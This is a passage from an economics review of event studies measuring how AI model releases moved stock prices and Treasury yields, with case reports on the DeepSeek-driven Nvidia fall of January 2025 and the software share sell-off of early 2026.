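The ranking doesn't follow the usual division between technology and other companies. In the S&P 500, the advertising-software company AppLovin had the most positive average exposure and the vaccine maker Moderna the most negative. Retail was the most positively exposed industry, and the average for high technology was close to zero. Many of the estimates for individual companies are probably wrong because they rely on only thirteen weeks of data, though some of the errors cancel out in groups of 680 companies.

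Borri and colleagues found a gap in weekly returns of 60.4 basis points overall between the most and least exposed fifths of stocks. The gap fell to 35.0 basis points when they controlled for movements in semiconductor shares in estimating exposure, so the chip boom may explain part of it. Abroad, the gap was 10 basis points a week in developed markets and statistically indistinguishable from zero in emerging markets.

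The event study covers 29 releases by "frontier providers" (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 36 by other developers. The table gives the average gap between the most and least exposed companies from the release day to the fifth trading day after it, with t-statistics in brackets.

| Adjustment | Frontier providers (29 releases) | Other developers (36 releases) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73% (3.31) | 0.98% (2.60) |
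| Market model | 1.23% (2.12) | 0.71% (1.75) |
| Three factors | 0.73% (1.37) | 0.43% (1.37) |
| Five factors | 0.75% (1.39) | 0.24% (0.71) |
| Five factors and momentum | 0.93% (1.80) | 0.25% (0.72) |

The unadjusted gap of 1.7% for frontier providers is clearly significant. After the fullest adjustment, the gap is 0.9% and significant only at the looser 10% level. When the adjustment uses three or five factors, the gap is not significant even at that level. The reaction to other developers' releases is weaker throughout and nearly disappears after adjustment.

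Part of the 1.7% would have arisen without any release. In weeks with no frontier release, the gap still grew by 34.3 basis points, or about 0.4% over six trading days. That leaves roughly 1.3 percentage points specific to the releases. This effect is modest compared with the one-day falls of 10% to 20% among legal and financial-data companies in February 2026.

The figures also don't show which group moved. A gap of 1.7% could equally mean that shares in the most exposed companies rose while the others stayed flat, which would not threaten financial stability, or that shares in the least exposed companies fell.

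The calendar also omits some relevant news. It lists new models, so it leaves out Anthropic's plugins of 30 January 2026, which were a product built on an existing model. It has no frontier release between 11 December 2025 and 5 February 2026, so the 1.7% figure excludes the sharp falls of 3 February.

### What "exposed to AI" means

Two studies can both report that exposed companies gained while referring to different companies. Babina (2026), in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, argues that datasets on companies and AI measure different things, such as inventing AI, using it, or what investors believe about it, and can therefore support different conclusions. For example, Borri and colleagues converted their company rankings into a ranking of occupations and compared it with several measures based on tasks, including the one by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The correlations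 were all between −0.08 and 0.08, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The technology company IBM shows how exposure to AI can be a risk as well as a benefit. In the ChatGPT study, it had the most exposed workforce among the largest US firms, and exposure generally went with gains because AI could lower a company's costs. In February 2026, IBM's shares had their steepest one-day drop since 2000 after Anthropic said its AI could modernise COBOL, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026). Many banks still run old COBOL programs, and companies like IBM earn money by maintaining them. AI that makes this work cheaper can reduce a company's staff costs, but it can also reduce what customers are willing to pay.

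### DeepSeek: gains for users, losses for suppliers

The release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 is the clearest case of gains and losses from the same news. Zhao (2025), in *Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value*, studied 3,474 US companies, excluding AI developers and makers of computers and chips. A company counted as exposed if anyone mentioned generative AI on its investor calls in 2023 or 2024, and 733 companies met this criterion.

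From 21 to 28 January, the exposed companies' stocks returned about 1.2 percentage points more than the rest, after controlling for industry, size and other characteristics. That is about $200 billion across companies worth a combined $16.7 trillion. Zhao attributes the gain to the fact that anyone could download R1 for free and run it on their own computers, which made AI cheaper and meant companies did not have to send confidential data to an outside supplier. Consistent with this, the gain was larger for companies short of money and for those with more secrets to protect.

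The exposed companies continued to do better over the following month, which makes it less likely that a brief wave of enthusiasm explains their gains. Zhao found no significant effect when repeating the test on the days before the release, or when sorting companies by how often they had mentioned tariffs. The AI developers and hardware suppliers that Zhao had left out lost 4.6% on average. Cheaper AI appears to have hurt its sellers and helped its buyers, although the buyers' gains were spread over hundreds of companies and attracted far less attention than Nvidia's loss.

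The evidence from China is less reliable. Li studied 152 listed Chinese AI companies and found an average cumulative abnormal return of 5.9% from the release day to the tenth trading day after it. The 38 suppliers of chips, servers and other computing equipment gained 15.1%, whereas American suppliers had lost value. Li suggests that demand for computing in China still far exceeded supply.

These results depend heavily on the window and on which index represents the market. The CSI 300 index covers large Chinese companies, and the CSI 1000 covers smaller ones.

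| Event window | Abnormal return against the CSI 300 | Abnormal return against the CSI 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| [−1, +1] | −1.8% | −2.1% |
| [0, +10] | +5.9% | +1.1% |
| [0, +20] | +3.6% | −4.2% |
| [−10, +10] | +4.6% | −3.2% |

The second set of figures differs in sign from the first in two of the four windows shown here, and its ten-day gain is four-fifths smaller. Much of the apparent reaction to DeepSeek may therefore have been part of a general rise in the shares of smaller Chinese companies over those weeks. Li, however, regards the second set as confirming the first.

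### When investors learned the news

An event study needs a date, but AI news often has several possible dates. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a US market holiday and the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Nvidia's shares crashed a week later. Zhao ended the event window on 28 January because US internet searches for DeepSeek peaked that day. Choosing a window this way risks picking the most dramatic days, though Zhao got similar results with other windows.

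*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) compares investors' reactions to DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3, a later Chinese model. Investors reacted to DeepSeek only after the first usage figures and analyses appeared, but they reacted to Kimi K3 immediately. Nvidia's share price fell 17.0% in the reaction to DeepSeek and 4.6% in the reaction to Kimi K3. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market, and the paper does not present them as estimates of what the releases caused.

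Gong's study of early 2026 shows how much can depend on a single day. It covers 31 US companies in three groups. Eight, including IBM and Accenture, sell services such as maintaining or modernising old software. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that may depend on such software. The control group is seven software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Salesforce and Adobe. Gong measured abnormal returns over three days around each of three dates.

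| Event in 2026 | Service vendors | Financial companies |
|---|---|---|
| 27 January: Anthropic webinar on AI coding for service firms | −2.2% | −1.0% |
| 24 February: news about AI and COBOL | −6.4% | −2.6% |
| 5 March: Anthropic report on AI and jobs | 0.0% | −3.1% |

The service vendors fell the most in February, as one would expect if investors thought AI would take over their work. They lost only 0.9% over 24 and 25 February, so about 5.5 points of their 6.4% fall came on 23 February, when CNBC covered the story. Gong treats 23 February as part of the same episode. An event window starting on 24 February would have missed most of the reaction.

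The financial companies' losses are harder to explain, because cheaper modernisation should save them money, and Gong expected that it might help them. Banks and insurers also respond to news about interest rates and bad loans that hardly affects software companies, so the gap between the financial companies and the control group may have had little to do with AI.

Some investors may also learn of a release before the public does. In Taiwan, Tung-Lin He's thesis *The Impact of OpenAI Product Releases on the Stock Prices* (2024) examined 55 AI-related stocks around the releases of GPT-1, GPT-2, GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4. For the four numbered models, the abnormal returns were most significant in the window from 20 days before the release to one day after it. The thesis suggests that investors may have traded on inside information. That is hard to believe for GPT-1, because few people outside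 AI research followed OpenAI when it came out in 2018. The stocks may have risen for other reasons.

In *OpenAI's technological announcements*, Chou, Chen and He (2026) found that Taiwanese AI stocks outperformed those of similar companies around OpenAI's announcements, and that the gap was larger over longer windows. A lasting reaction to the announcements would produce this pattern, but so would a long boom in AI stocks, regardless of what OpenAI announced. Brokers also tend to label companies as AI stocks after their shares have risen, so the study's list of AI stocks would favour past winners if it was compiled after some of the releases.

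The evidence for early reactions is somewhat better in the United States. Borri and colleagues found that the gap between the most and least exposed companies widened by about 0.4 points on the day before a frontier release, compared with about 0.1 points on an average day. After full adjustment, however, the 0.4-point figure drops to about 0.16.

Releases also cluster because developers watch one another. OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, and Google presented Gemini 1.5 Flash the next day. Their six-day windows share five days, so the average counts much of the same price movement twice. OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model came out on the same day, according to the release calendar in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025). Other news can also overlap with a release. Meta's Llama 4, one of the 29 frontier releases, appeared on 5 April 2025, three days after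 President Trump announced sweeping tariffs.

### Many companies, few observations

When many companies react to the same release on the same day, together they provide little more than one observation. The 5.9% gain in Li's results has a t-statistic of 15.2, which would normally rule out chance. But that t-statistic treats each company on each of the 11 days as a separate observation, giving 1,672 observations from 152 companies. Counting each company once lowers it to about 4.6.

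Even this assumes that the companies moved independently of one another. If they did not, the t-statistic has to be divided by

√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

where N is the number of companies and ρ is the average correlation between their abnormal returns. With 152 companies and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is about 4, and the t-statistic falls from 4.6 to 1.1. A result that looked certain could then easily be chance. Companies in one industry, which investors often buy and sell together, may well have a correlation of that size.

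One solution is to treat each release as a single observation, as Borri and colleagues did. Their t-statistics depend on how much the gap varied between releases, so correlation between companies on the same day does not inflate them. Overlapping windows still inflate them, and the sample has only 29 releases, which may be why the estimates become uncertain so quickly after factor adjustments.

Another approach is to compare the release day with many ordinary days for the same group of shares. If the group often rises or falls by 5% against the market without any AI news, a 5% fall after a release is weak evidence that the release caused it.

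### The missing fall in the market

The most serious limitation of event studies for assessing financial stability is that abnormal returns exclude the market's movement. In the earlier example, a 9% fall in the AI companies that make up half of an index lowered the whole index by 4.5%. If every share has a beta of 1, the abnormal return would be −4.5% for the AI companies, half of their actual loss, and +4.5% for the other companies, even though their prices did not move.

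If the news lowered every share price by 9%, all abnormal returns would be zero, so an event study would show no reaction to the event with the greatest potential to force indebted investors to sell.

This also affects how to read the $200 billion that Zhao estimated for users of AI, which measures how much better they did than companies that had not mentioned generative AI. Their own shares may have risen by less. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia's worst day, the S&P 500 fell by 1.5% and the Nasdaq-100 by nearly 3%.

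Gong's study uses the control group as the benchmark, so the control group's average abnormal return is always zero. But several companies in that group sell the kind of SaaS products that investors feared AI would replace. If the control group lost 4% in those three days, the vendors' average fall of 6.4% relative to it would mean an actual loss of about 10%.

Trading volume suggests that the February news also affected the control group. Gong compared the logarithm of each company's daily volume with its usual level and added up the differences. The total over three days was 0.73 for the service vendors and 0.70 for the control group, which means both groups traded roughly a quarter more than usual. Volume does not show whether prices rose or fell, but a control group that reacts this strongly to the news is a poor measure of what would have happened without it.

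A researcher interested in financial stability could use the same release dates but study total returns, including those of companies with no link to AI. The worst days would matter more than the average, because a single crash can trigger margin calls even if markets stay calm after 28 other releases. Share prices alone would not show who sold or whether lenders had forced them to, so the researcher would also need data on investors' holdings and debts.

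Despite their limits, event studies are useful for identifying who would take the first losses. A bank that lends to software-service companies can learn from Gong's results that its borrowers may all lose value on the same day, but not how far the whole market would fall. Expectations about the whole economy are easier to detect in government bond yields, which *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* examines around many of the same releases.

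## Event studies of AI releases and bond yields

The US government borrows by selling bonds called Treasuries. A Treasury's yield is the yearly return an investor earns by buying it at today's price and holding it until the government repays it. The payments are fixed, so the yield rises when the price falls. Investors also use Treasury yields to value almost all other assets, because the return they require on a share or a company loan is roughly the yield on a safe government bond plus extra for risk. If AI news moved Treasury yields, it would therefore cause the widest form of correlated repricing, affecting almost all assets at once.

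In the earlier example, a share is worth 25 times next year's dividend when r is 9% and g is 5%. If Treasury yields rise by just 0.1 percentage points (10 basis points) and r rises by the same amount, the share loses 2.4% of its value. A bond that makes a single payment in 30 years loses almost 3%.

### Why both rapid growth and catastrophe should raise rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect AI to transform the world for better or worse. People have less reason to save if they expect to be much richer in ten years, or if they expect humanity to die out before they can spend their savings. Fewer people then want to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher rate.

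The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + γg

Here r is the real interest rate on a safe loan and g is the expected growth of consumption. ρ measures impatience and the risk of not living to spend the money, while γ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1% and γ is 1, growth of 1% a year gives an interest rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, which Chow and colleagues use as their benchmark for transformative AI, gives 31%. A 1% yearly risk of extinction adds about one percentage point to ρ and therefore to the interest rate.

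Uncertainty about growth lowers the rate, because people save more when they are unsure how well off they will be. The reduction is ½γ²σ², where σ is the standard deviation of growth. With γ at 1, a rise in σ from zero to 20% would offset two extra percentage points of expected growth.

Share prices are a poorer guide to such beliefs. When γ is 1, a one-point rise in expected growth raises the safe interest rate by one point. If dividends grow in line with consumption, r − g stays the same, and so does the share price. A bond's payments are fixed, so faster growth affects its price only through the interest rate.

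In an earlier essay, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly underestimating it. To support this argument, they later compared long-term forecasts and interest rates across many countries, and found that higher expected growth goes with higher real rates. But that evidence comes from ordinary differences in growth and can't show what would happen at 30% growth. They also name exceptions. For example, if AI keeps producing new goods that people badly want, extra money stays valuable and rates need not rise.

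### Yields fell around releases

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI*, tested whether yields move when AI developers release major models. They compared yields 15 trading days before and 15 trading days after each of 15 release dates in 2023 and 2024. The window starts before the release because some outsiders try new models before the public does.

Median yields on most Treasuries fell by more than 10 basis points around AI releases, and yields on inflation-protected Treasuries and corporate bonds fell too. To test whether chance could explain this, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the calculation for 5,000 sets of random dates. The p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect, was 0.038 for 30-year Treasuries. For ten-year Treasuries it was 0.15, which is not statistically significant.

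Bond yields typically moved no more around AI releases than around random dates, but more of the movements were downward. The researchers had expected unusually large movements in either direction.

Fifteen declines of about 10 basis points add up to 1.5 percentage points, which is large relative to average long-term yields of around 4.25%. The total is approximate because some of the windows overlap.

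In Andrews and Farboodi's model, a fall in yields this large means that the average release led investors either to expect lower consumption growth or to think extreme outcomes less likely. The extreme outcomes are "doom", in which humanity dies out, and "bliss", in which AI ends scarcity. Bond prices cannot show which of the two became less likely, because a future payment is worthless to its owner in both. Greater uncertainty about growth could also lower yields, but its effect should build up over time and so lower rates for distant years most. Andrews and Farboodi found no such pattern.

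If a lower perceived chance of doom or bliss explains the whole decline in yields, the yearly probability of these outcomes fell by 0.208 percentage points per release, or 3.12 points over 15 releases. Investors must then have started with a probability of at least 3.12% a year, or 61% over 30 years, which few bond investors can have believed in early 2023. If lower expected growth explains the decline and γ is 2, expected annual growth fell by 1.56 percentage points, which is most of the growth that forecasters normally expect in the United States. Both results are so extreme that the model, or the assumption that the releases caused the decline, is probably wrong.

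In a July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi extended the sample to 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The implied effects per release are about half as large as before, but add up to similar totals. They also sorted the releases by how forecasts on Metaculus, a forecasting website, changed around each one. When forecasters moved their expected date for general AI closer (17 releases), yields fell clearly. When they moved it further away (13 releases), yields showed no significant change. Investors' disappointment with the new models is therefore unlikely to explain the fall in yields.

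### Closed and open models had opposite effects

Almost all the models in the original study were closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, such as DeepSeek's R1, and run or modify it. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, the economist Daniel Björkegren examined 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed. The median yield on long-term Treasuries fell by roughly 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by roughly 10 around open ones. The net effect across all releases was close to zero.

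With so many releases, one model's window often overlaps another's. Björkegren therefore used a regression that divides each day's change in yield between the releases around it:

change in yield = μ + (effect of each nearby release) + ε

The usual daily trend is μ, and ε is everything else that moved yields that day. If a day comes three days after one release and five days before another, the regression treats the change in yield that day as the sum of a typical "three days after" effect and a typical "five days before" effect. The total response is the sum of the typical effects for all 31 days of the window. The method assumes that overlapping effects add up and that releases of the same kind have the same effect.

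On this measure, 30-year Treasury yields fell by 13 to 18 basis points around closed releases and rose by 11 to 15 around open ones. The rise is less certain than the fall and becomes harder to distinguish from the general trend after controls for other economic news. Yields on corporate bonds with maturities above three years moved much like Treasury yields. Yields on inflation-protected Treasuries fell by 7 to 10 basis points around closed releases and rose by 7 to 9 around open ones, so part of the difference between closed and open releases in ordinary Treasury yields reflects expected inflation.

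The results for other markets are weaker. The VIX, an index of how volatile investors expect US shares to be, may have risen around open releases relative to closed ones, mostly in 2023 and 2024. In those two years, shares in Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Google and Amazon did worse around open releases than around closed ones. In the full sample, the difference was slightly positive for Google and Amazon. Many of these estimates are not statistically significant, so they are poor evidence that open models harm technology shares in general.

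Björkegren also divided the releases by the model's performance, its distance from the best model available, the change in Metaculus forecasts and, for open models, country of origin. None of these divisions explained the yields consistently. The difference between open and closed releases is significant at the 1% level, but this is weaker evidence than it would be if Björkegren had tested only that division. The result for forecasts also conflicts with the later finding of Andrews and Farboodi, whose main sample contains only closed models. They report similar results after adding Meta and DeepSeek, so the pooled effect seems to depend heavily on which releases a researcher counts.

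### Why good AI news might lower yields

Some economists think good AI news could lower yields even if it raises expected growth. One reason is that the gains may go to shareholders, while workers who fear for their wages save more and buy safe bonds. In a model by Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that investors require on shares rises from 6% to over 20%, so falling Treasury yields would not be good news for shareholders. But *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) presents a model in which expecting such AI raises interest rates substantially, so theory alone evidently does not settle the direction of the effect.

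Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, attribute the fall in yields to a different cause. They argue that faster growth makes the government's debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy while much government spending does not. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt and could lower yields by about 70 basis points. The observed declines are far smaller, so even a slight expected improvement in productivity growth could account for them.

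If yields fell mainly because investors expected higher tax revenue to make a US government default less likely, the price of insurance against default should also fall around releases. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in that price. Corporate yields also fell about as much as Treasury yields, although companies do not collect taxes.

The distribution of gains might explain why open models would have the opposite effect, which neither safer government debt nor lower expected growth obviously explains. A closed model could enrich a few owners who save most of what they gain, while an open one could lead many firms to borrow and invest in their own systems. Björkegren mentions the distribution of gains and firms' demand for credit as possibilities, but he cannot test them with his data.

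### Other news in the same weeks

All these explanations assume that AI releases moved yields, but a six-week window also includes many other events that affect Treasuries. GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and sent investors looking for safe assets. Three more releases came between 3 November and 6 December 2023. In the last two months of that year, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by about a percentage point as investors began to expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates. The original study found larger declines in 2023 than in 2024, as one would expect if the bank's collapse and the change in rate expectations contributed.

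Andrews and Farboodi found that removing any one release date hardly changed their results, but removing certain pairs or trios made them insignificant. The declines in yields after releases that brought forecasts forward remained significant at longer maturities when they controlled for economic surprises, the VIX and the tone of the news.

AI releases come in bunches, so a single fall in yields can affect several of them at once, whereas random dates are usually spread out. In their most demanding check, Andrews and Farboodi therefore shifted the whole release calendar forwards and backwards through the history of yields by up to 199 trading days. For the 15-day window, the p-value, adjusted for the number of bonds tested, rose from 0.039 with random dates to 0.080 with the shifted calendar. With 30 days either side, neither test gave a significant result. For the releases that brought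 forecasts forward, however, the 15-day result was significant even with the shifted calendar (p = 0.03).

A narrower window leaves less room for other news. Lustig, Kung and Paron report that the ten-year yield fell by 6.6 basis points over three days around 17 releases, compared with 9.0 over fifteen days. The bond investor PIMCO looked only at release days in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates*. It reports that a market measure of expected real interest rates five to ten years ahead rose by about 100 basis points in total from January 2023, but fell by a total of about 100 on the 43 days with major releases. If that rate typically moves by 6 basis points a day, its total change over 43 random days would have a standard deviation of about 39 points, so a fall of 100 would be unusual. However, PIMCO reports no such test, and many of its releases are ones the other researchers also used.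 The evidence for some link between closed releases and lower yields is fairly good, but the evidence for its size and cause is poor.

### A slow drift is easier to absorb than a shock

The speed of a rise in yields matters because indebted investors must find money or buyers before their lenders act. Suppose a fund has $1 billion of its own, borrows $19 billion, and buys bonds that each make a single payment in ten years. If yields rise by 10 basis points, the bonds lose about 1%, or $200 million, which is a fifth of the fund's own money. To return to its original leverage, the fund has to sell $3.8 billion of bonds. If yields rise this much in one afternoon, the fund may face a margin call, and its sales may push prices down further. If the rise is spread over 30 trading days, the sales average about $127 million a day, which the Treasury market can easily absorb. Lenders are also less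 likely to raise margins when prices move gradually.

The releases studied so far resemble the gradual case. Andrews and Farboodi found no unusual trading volume in Treasuries around them, and large forced sales would probably have increased volume. But their estimates are averages, so they provide little evidence about a single release that alarmed the market.

When yields fall, existing bonds gain value, which helps banks and funds that own them. Rising yields are more dangerous for indebted bondholders, and in 2026 yields rose for reasons other than AI releases. Reuters' *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) reports that 30-year Treasury yields in May reached their highest level since 2007. Analysts blamed inflation fears, changing expectations of Federal Reserve policy and heavy borrowing for AI infrastructure.

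News of that borrowing affects yields differently from a capability announcement. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026), in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*, explain that borrowing by data-centre developers adds to the supply of long-term debt that investors must hold. Investors may then demand higher yields on Treasuries as well. MSCI (2026) is more sceptical in *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields*, because the effect is strongest when investors see AI companies' bonds as close substitutes for Treasuries. Since autumn 2025, many of the largest technology companies have had to pay wider spreads, which makes their bonds less like government debt.

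## Case reports: chip stocks in January 2025 and software stocks in early 2026

Treasury yields have drifted around most AI releases, but stocks have twice reacted much more sharply. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost more market value in one day than any company before it. In early 2026, shares in US software companies fell for seven trading days in a row. Nvidia's shares returned to their previous price within a month, but software shares kept falling and in April were lower than at any point in February.

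### The fall of 27 January 2025

DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, released R1 on Monday 20 January 2025. The model was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific problems, and far cheaper. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek put the computing cost of training R1's base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside researchers had estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $79 million. Most of the evidence for these savings came from DeepSeek, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* notes that later analyses questioned it.

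The model's low cost worried investors more than its quality did, because analysts' forecasts for chip makers assumed that AI developers would keep buying enormous numbers of chips.

On Monday 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17%. The Edge Singapore puts the loss in market value at $589 billion, and Reuters' *Nasdaq gains 2% as tech shares recover from Monday sell-off* (2025) puts it at $593 billion. Both figures are more than double the previous one-day record of $279 billion, which Nvidia had set in September 2024. These records partly reflect Nvidia's size, since an ordinary one-day fall at a company worth $3.5 trillion can wipe out more value than the collapse of a smaller company. In percentage terms, it was Nvidia's worst day since March 2020.

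The table combines closing prices from the Milwaukee Independent with figures for Meta and the semiconductor index from the comparison of R1 and Kimi K3.

| Share or index | Change on 27 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Vistra (power producer) | −28.3% |
| Constellation Energy (power producer) | −20.8% |
| Nvidia | −16.9% |
| SOX index of semiconductor shares | −9.1% |
| Nasdaq Composite | −3.1% |
| S&P 500 | −1.5% |
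| Dow Jones Industrial Average | +0.7% |
| Meta | +1.9% |

Shares in power producers fell even further than Nvidia's because investors had bought them hoping the companies would sell electricity to data centres. Power shares had risen 20% since the start of the year, according to Gulf News' *DeepSeek’s AI model just upended the white-hot US power market*, so part of the fall reversed gains made within the previous four weeks.

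Most other shares rose that day, including those of 351 companies in the S&P 500. The index still lost 1.5% because Nvidia, which made up about 7% of it, fell 17%. That fall alone lowered the index by about 1.2 percentage points.

Some investors moved into government bonds, and the ten-year Treasury yield fell from 4.62% to 4.52% in one day. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields typically fell by about that much over six weeks around a release. Björkegren found that yields tend to rise around the release of open models, but an average is a poor guide to any single release.

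### Why a week passed

Investors had four full trading days, from 21 to 24 January, to react to the public release of R1 and its prices. DeepSeek had published the training cost even earlier, in December 2024, with V3, the model on which it built R1. If share prices immediately reflected public information, investors should have had little left to react to on 27 January.

Investors may have needed time to check DeepSeek's claims. A specialist could test R1 on the first day, but most fund managers had to wait for outside analyses and for signs that people were using it. The comparison of R1 and Kimi K3 favours this explanation.

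Good news about AI spending may also have obscured the bad news. In the same week, President Trump announced that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank would invest up to $500 billion in AI infrastructure, and shares linked to the project jumped. On Friday 24 January, Meta's chief executive said the company would invest up to $65 billion that year. Both plans involved buying more chips, which gave investors a reason not to doubt demand.

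The remaining explanation is public attention. Zhao reports that on Sunday 26 January, with markets closed, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Over the same weekend, a 12,000-word essay spread widely online. In it, the blogger Jeffrey Emanuel explained why Nvidia's shares might fall. According to Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, 35 people read the essay the day after he published it, before two well-known investors shared it with their 4.4 million followers. DeepSeek was only one of the reasons Emanuel gave, according to Axios' *The new AI trade emerging after DeepSeek shock* (2025).

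This sequence resembles Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which investors with private doubts wait for a public event before they sell. By Monday morning, investors knew about DeepSeek and knew that other investors did too, although the app ranking contained no information about how many chips R1 needed.

The evidence on attention is partly circular. *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), a study of social network posts, dates the peak of public attention to 27 January partly on the basis of the market's reaction. US internet searches for DeepSeek climbed all week but peaked only after the crash, so some people must have been searching because Nvidia had fallen.

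One episode is not enough evidence to distinguish between these explanations, and all three may be right. For lenders, the release date is a poor predictor of when prices will move.

The immediate reaction to Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, suggests that investors had learned from DeepSeek to watch such releases. But K3 gave them less reason to doubt the demand for chips, because running a standard set of tests on it cost 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a far smaller saving than R1 had offered. Shares in rival Chinese developers fell the most, with Zhipu AI down 35.1% and MiniMax down 17.1% over two days. The S&P 500 lost 1.5%, the same as after DeepSeek. But the war between the United States and Iran had flared up again that week and chip shares were already falling, so K3 may have had little to do with the fall in the index.

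### How Nvidia recovered

Nvidia rose 8.9% on 28 January, according to Inquirer's *Nvidia, US stocks close higher after Chinese AI shock*. It needed to rise about 20% to recover from its 17% fall, so it was still more than 9% below its old price. The wider market recovered faster. The S&P 500 regained over half of its loss that day, according to ClickOrlando's *Stock market today* (2025), and the Nasdaq-100 regained all of its loss within days, according to Sherwood News' *One year after the DeepSeek freak*. On 18 February, Nvidia traded above $143, higher than just before the fall, and The Japan Times (2025) declared the panic over.

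The shares then fell again, to just above $94 in April, partly because of US trade restrictions. They closed at a record $154.31 on 25 June, according to Quartz's *Nvidia stock hits a record*.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in February 2025 that investors had got DeepSeek wrong (Nolan, 2025, *Jensen Huang says investors got it wrong over DeepSeek stock selloff*). Huang had an obvious interest in saying so, but later sales supported the claim. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Weekly use of AI models through OpenRouter rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The leading US developers' closed models fell from 64% to 23% of the total, but their use still grew almost fortyfold. Cheaper AI led people to use so much more of it that demand for chips did not fall.

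Investors who sold on 27 January were wrong about demand, but even a small chance of much lower chip sales would have justified some fall in the price. The recovery over the next three weeks was partly a response to news that the large technology companies were keeping their spending plans. The rebound the next day is better evidence of overreaction, because investors had learned little about chip demand overnight.

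Forced selling probably made the fall somewhat steeper. A fund that promises double Nvidia's daily return had to sell exposure worth about 34% of its assets that day (2 × 1 × 16.9%). Indebted investors who needed cash would also have sold shares unrelated to AI, but most of those rose. Corporate lenders stayed calm too. *Markets caught in cross-currents* (2025), a March review by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation owned by central banks, describes credit spreads that narrowed further and only "a few jitters" over AI and government policy.

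### Software shares in January and February 2026

The software sell-off had no single starting date. BIS's *Markets recalibrate amid shifting currents* (2026) reports that software shares fell almost 30% between October 2025 and February 2026. According to GDN Online, Oracle lost nearly half its value from 29 October to 5 February, and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, lost more than 40%.

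On 12 January 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Cowork. By the end of the month, a large iShares exchange-traded fund of software shares had lost 15%, its worst month since 2008. Alphabet's Project Genie, which creates virtual worlds from text or image prompts, also unsettled investors, and video-game shares fell in late January after Alphabet began to release it.

Anthropic released the 11 plugins on Friday 30 January, and the heaviest selling came on Tuesday 3 February. Easton, Ren and Reinicke (*Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout*) report that a Goldman Sachs basket of US software shares fell 6% and an index of financial-services companies fell almost 7%. The losses reached firms with little connection to legal work. The payments company PayPal, the travel site Expedia and the credit bureau Equifax each lost more than 10%, according to InvestmentNews' *AI fears slam software stocks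 as Anthropic, Apple sharpen competition* (2026). ITPro reports that the advertising groups Omnicom and Publicis fell 11% and 9% that week. In India, an index of software-services exporters fell 6% on Wednesday, its worst day in nearly six years.

In early trading on Thursday 5 February, the London Stock Exchange Group regained 7.7% and RELX 5.2%, according to Reuters' *US software stocks stabilize after bruising selloff on AI disruption fears* (2026). But Singh and Ahmed report that the S&P 500's software and services index closed down 4.6%, its seventh fall in a row.

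That same day, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, which can coordinate teams of AI agents and which the company recommended for financial research. According to *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026), FactSet fell 10% after the release, and the ratings companies S&P Global and Moody's also fell sharply. All three sell financial information, which suggests that investors were reacting to what the model could do. But OpenAI released a coding model on the same day, and Alphabet had just announced higher AI spending than investors expected, so the sector-wide fall had several possible causes.

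Software shares rebounded on Friday 6 February and Monday 9 February, but security-software companies and IBM then fell after the Anthropic news described earlier. By 23 February the S&P software and services index was 25% lower than on 12 January, according to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*. Software shares recovered part of the loss on 24 February.

### Why the published losses differ

Press reports of the early-February losses range from $285 billion to about $2 trillion. Most of the figures are compatible because they cover different companies and periods.

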